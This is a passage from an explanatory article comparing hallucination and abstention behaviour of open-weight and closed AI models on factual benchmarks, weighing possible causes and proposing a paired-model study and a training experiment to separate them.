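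Other filters disadvantage closed models. SimpleQA included only questions that an OpenAI model had got wrong at least once, which lowers the scores of OpenAI's models relative to models that weren't used to choose the questions.

Older training data puts older open-weight models at little disadvantage. Jackson and colleagues estimated when the answer to each question first became publicly available, and fewer than 2 per cent of the answers dated from 2025. Training data that ended in 2024 could therefore have included the answer to almost every question.

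Favouritism by the grading model also seems unlikely to explain the gap. A Google model graded the original AA-Omniscience, but Gemini 3 Pro had one of the highest hallucination rates among leading models. An OpenAI model grades the revised test, on which Google and Anthropic lead. A grader could still have a smaller bias, for example if it recognised one company's way of expressing doubt more reliably than another's.

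### A study that could separate the causes

Meta's models would be a good place to start. Researchers could run Muse Spark Open on their own computers and compare it with Muse Spark 1.3 and, if Meta still offers it, Muse Spark 1.2, using both through Meta's interface. Meta says the open version can run on two Apple desktop computers (M5 Ultra Mac Studios), so equipment need not be a serious obstacle. Researchers could add pairs of open and closed models from Google, OpenAI and Alibaba, which keeps its Max models closed but publishes the weights of other Qwen models. The models in each pair should have come out within a month or two of each other and be as close in size as possible.

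Researchers would give each model the same factual test with the same instructions, first allowing it to decline questions and then requiring an answer to each one it had declined. They would also ask for its confidence in every answer. They would repeat the test several times to average out random variation in refusals.

Artificial Analysis already collects part of this information. On HLE-Diamond, a test of 1,000 very hard questions, it asks every model for a confidence score with its answer. Half of the questions test knowledge and half test reasoning. If it published discrimination (how well the scores separate correct answers from incorrect ones) for the knowledge half, readers would be able to compare models regardless of how willing each one is to answer.

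The researchers would have to record policy refusals separately and prevent a second model from answering in place of the first. If a safety filter blocked a question for one model, they should remove that question for every model. Two grading models from different companies could mark each reply, and people could check the replies where the marks differ.

Each explanation predicts a different result.

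| Explanation | Expected result if it is the main cause |
|---|---|
| Knowledge | The gap disappears between models with the same accuracy on forced answers |
| Post-training | Large differences appear between models that share a base model, whether they are open or closed |
| Product | The same weights give different results inside and outside the developer's product |
| Selection | The gap disappears when researchers include all models of similar size and date, not only the leaders |

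Several of these results could occur together. For example, closed models could have a large lead in accuracy because they know more and a smaller lead in discrimination because of post-training.

The number of developers would limit such a study more than the number of questions. If a model declines 1,000 questions and gets 20 per cent of them right when forced to answer, the standard error is only about 1.3 percentage points. But few companies produce comparable open and closed models. With one pair each from Meta, Google, OpenAI and Alibaba, the closed model would do better in all four pairs one time in sixteen even if being closed made no difference.

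A training experiment would give stronger evidence about causes than any comparison of finished models. Researchers could reward Muse Spark Open for declining questions it would otherwise get wrong, then compare the answers it gives before and after training when it isn't allowed to decline. PyTorch reports that TorchTitan, a free training program, has supported reinforcement learning on Muse Spark Open since the model's release. If the retrained model declined as well as the best closed models of similar accuracy, post-training would be enough to close the gap, even in a model with public weights.
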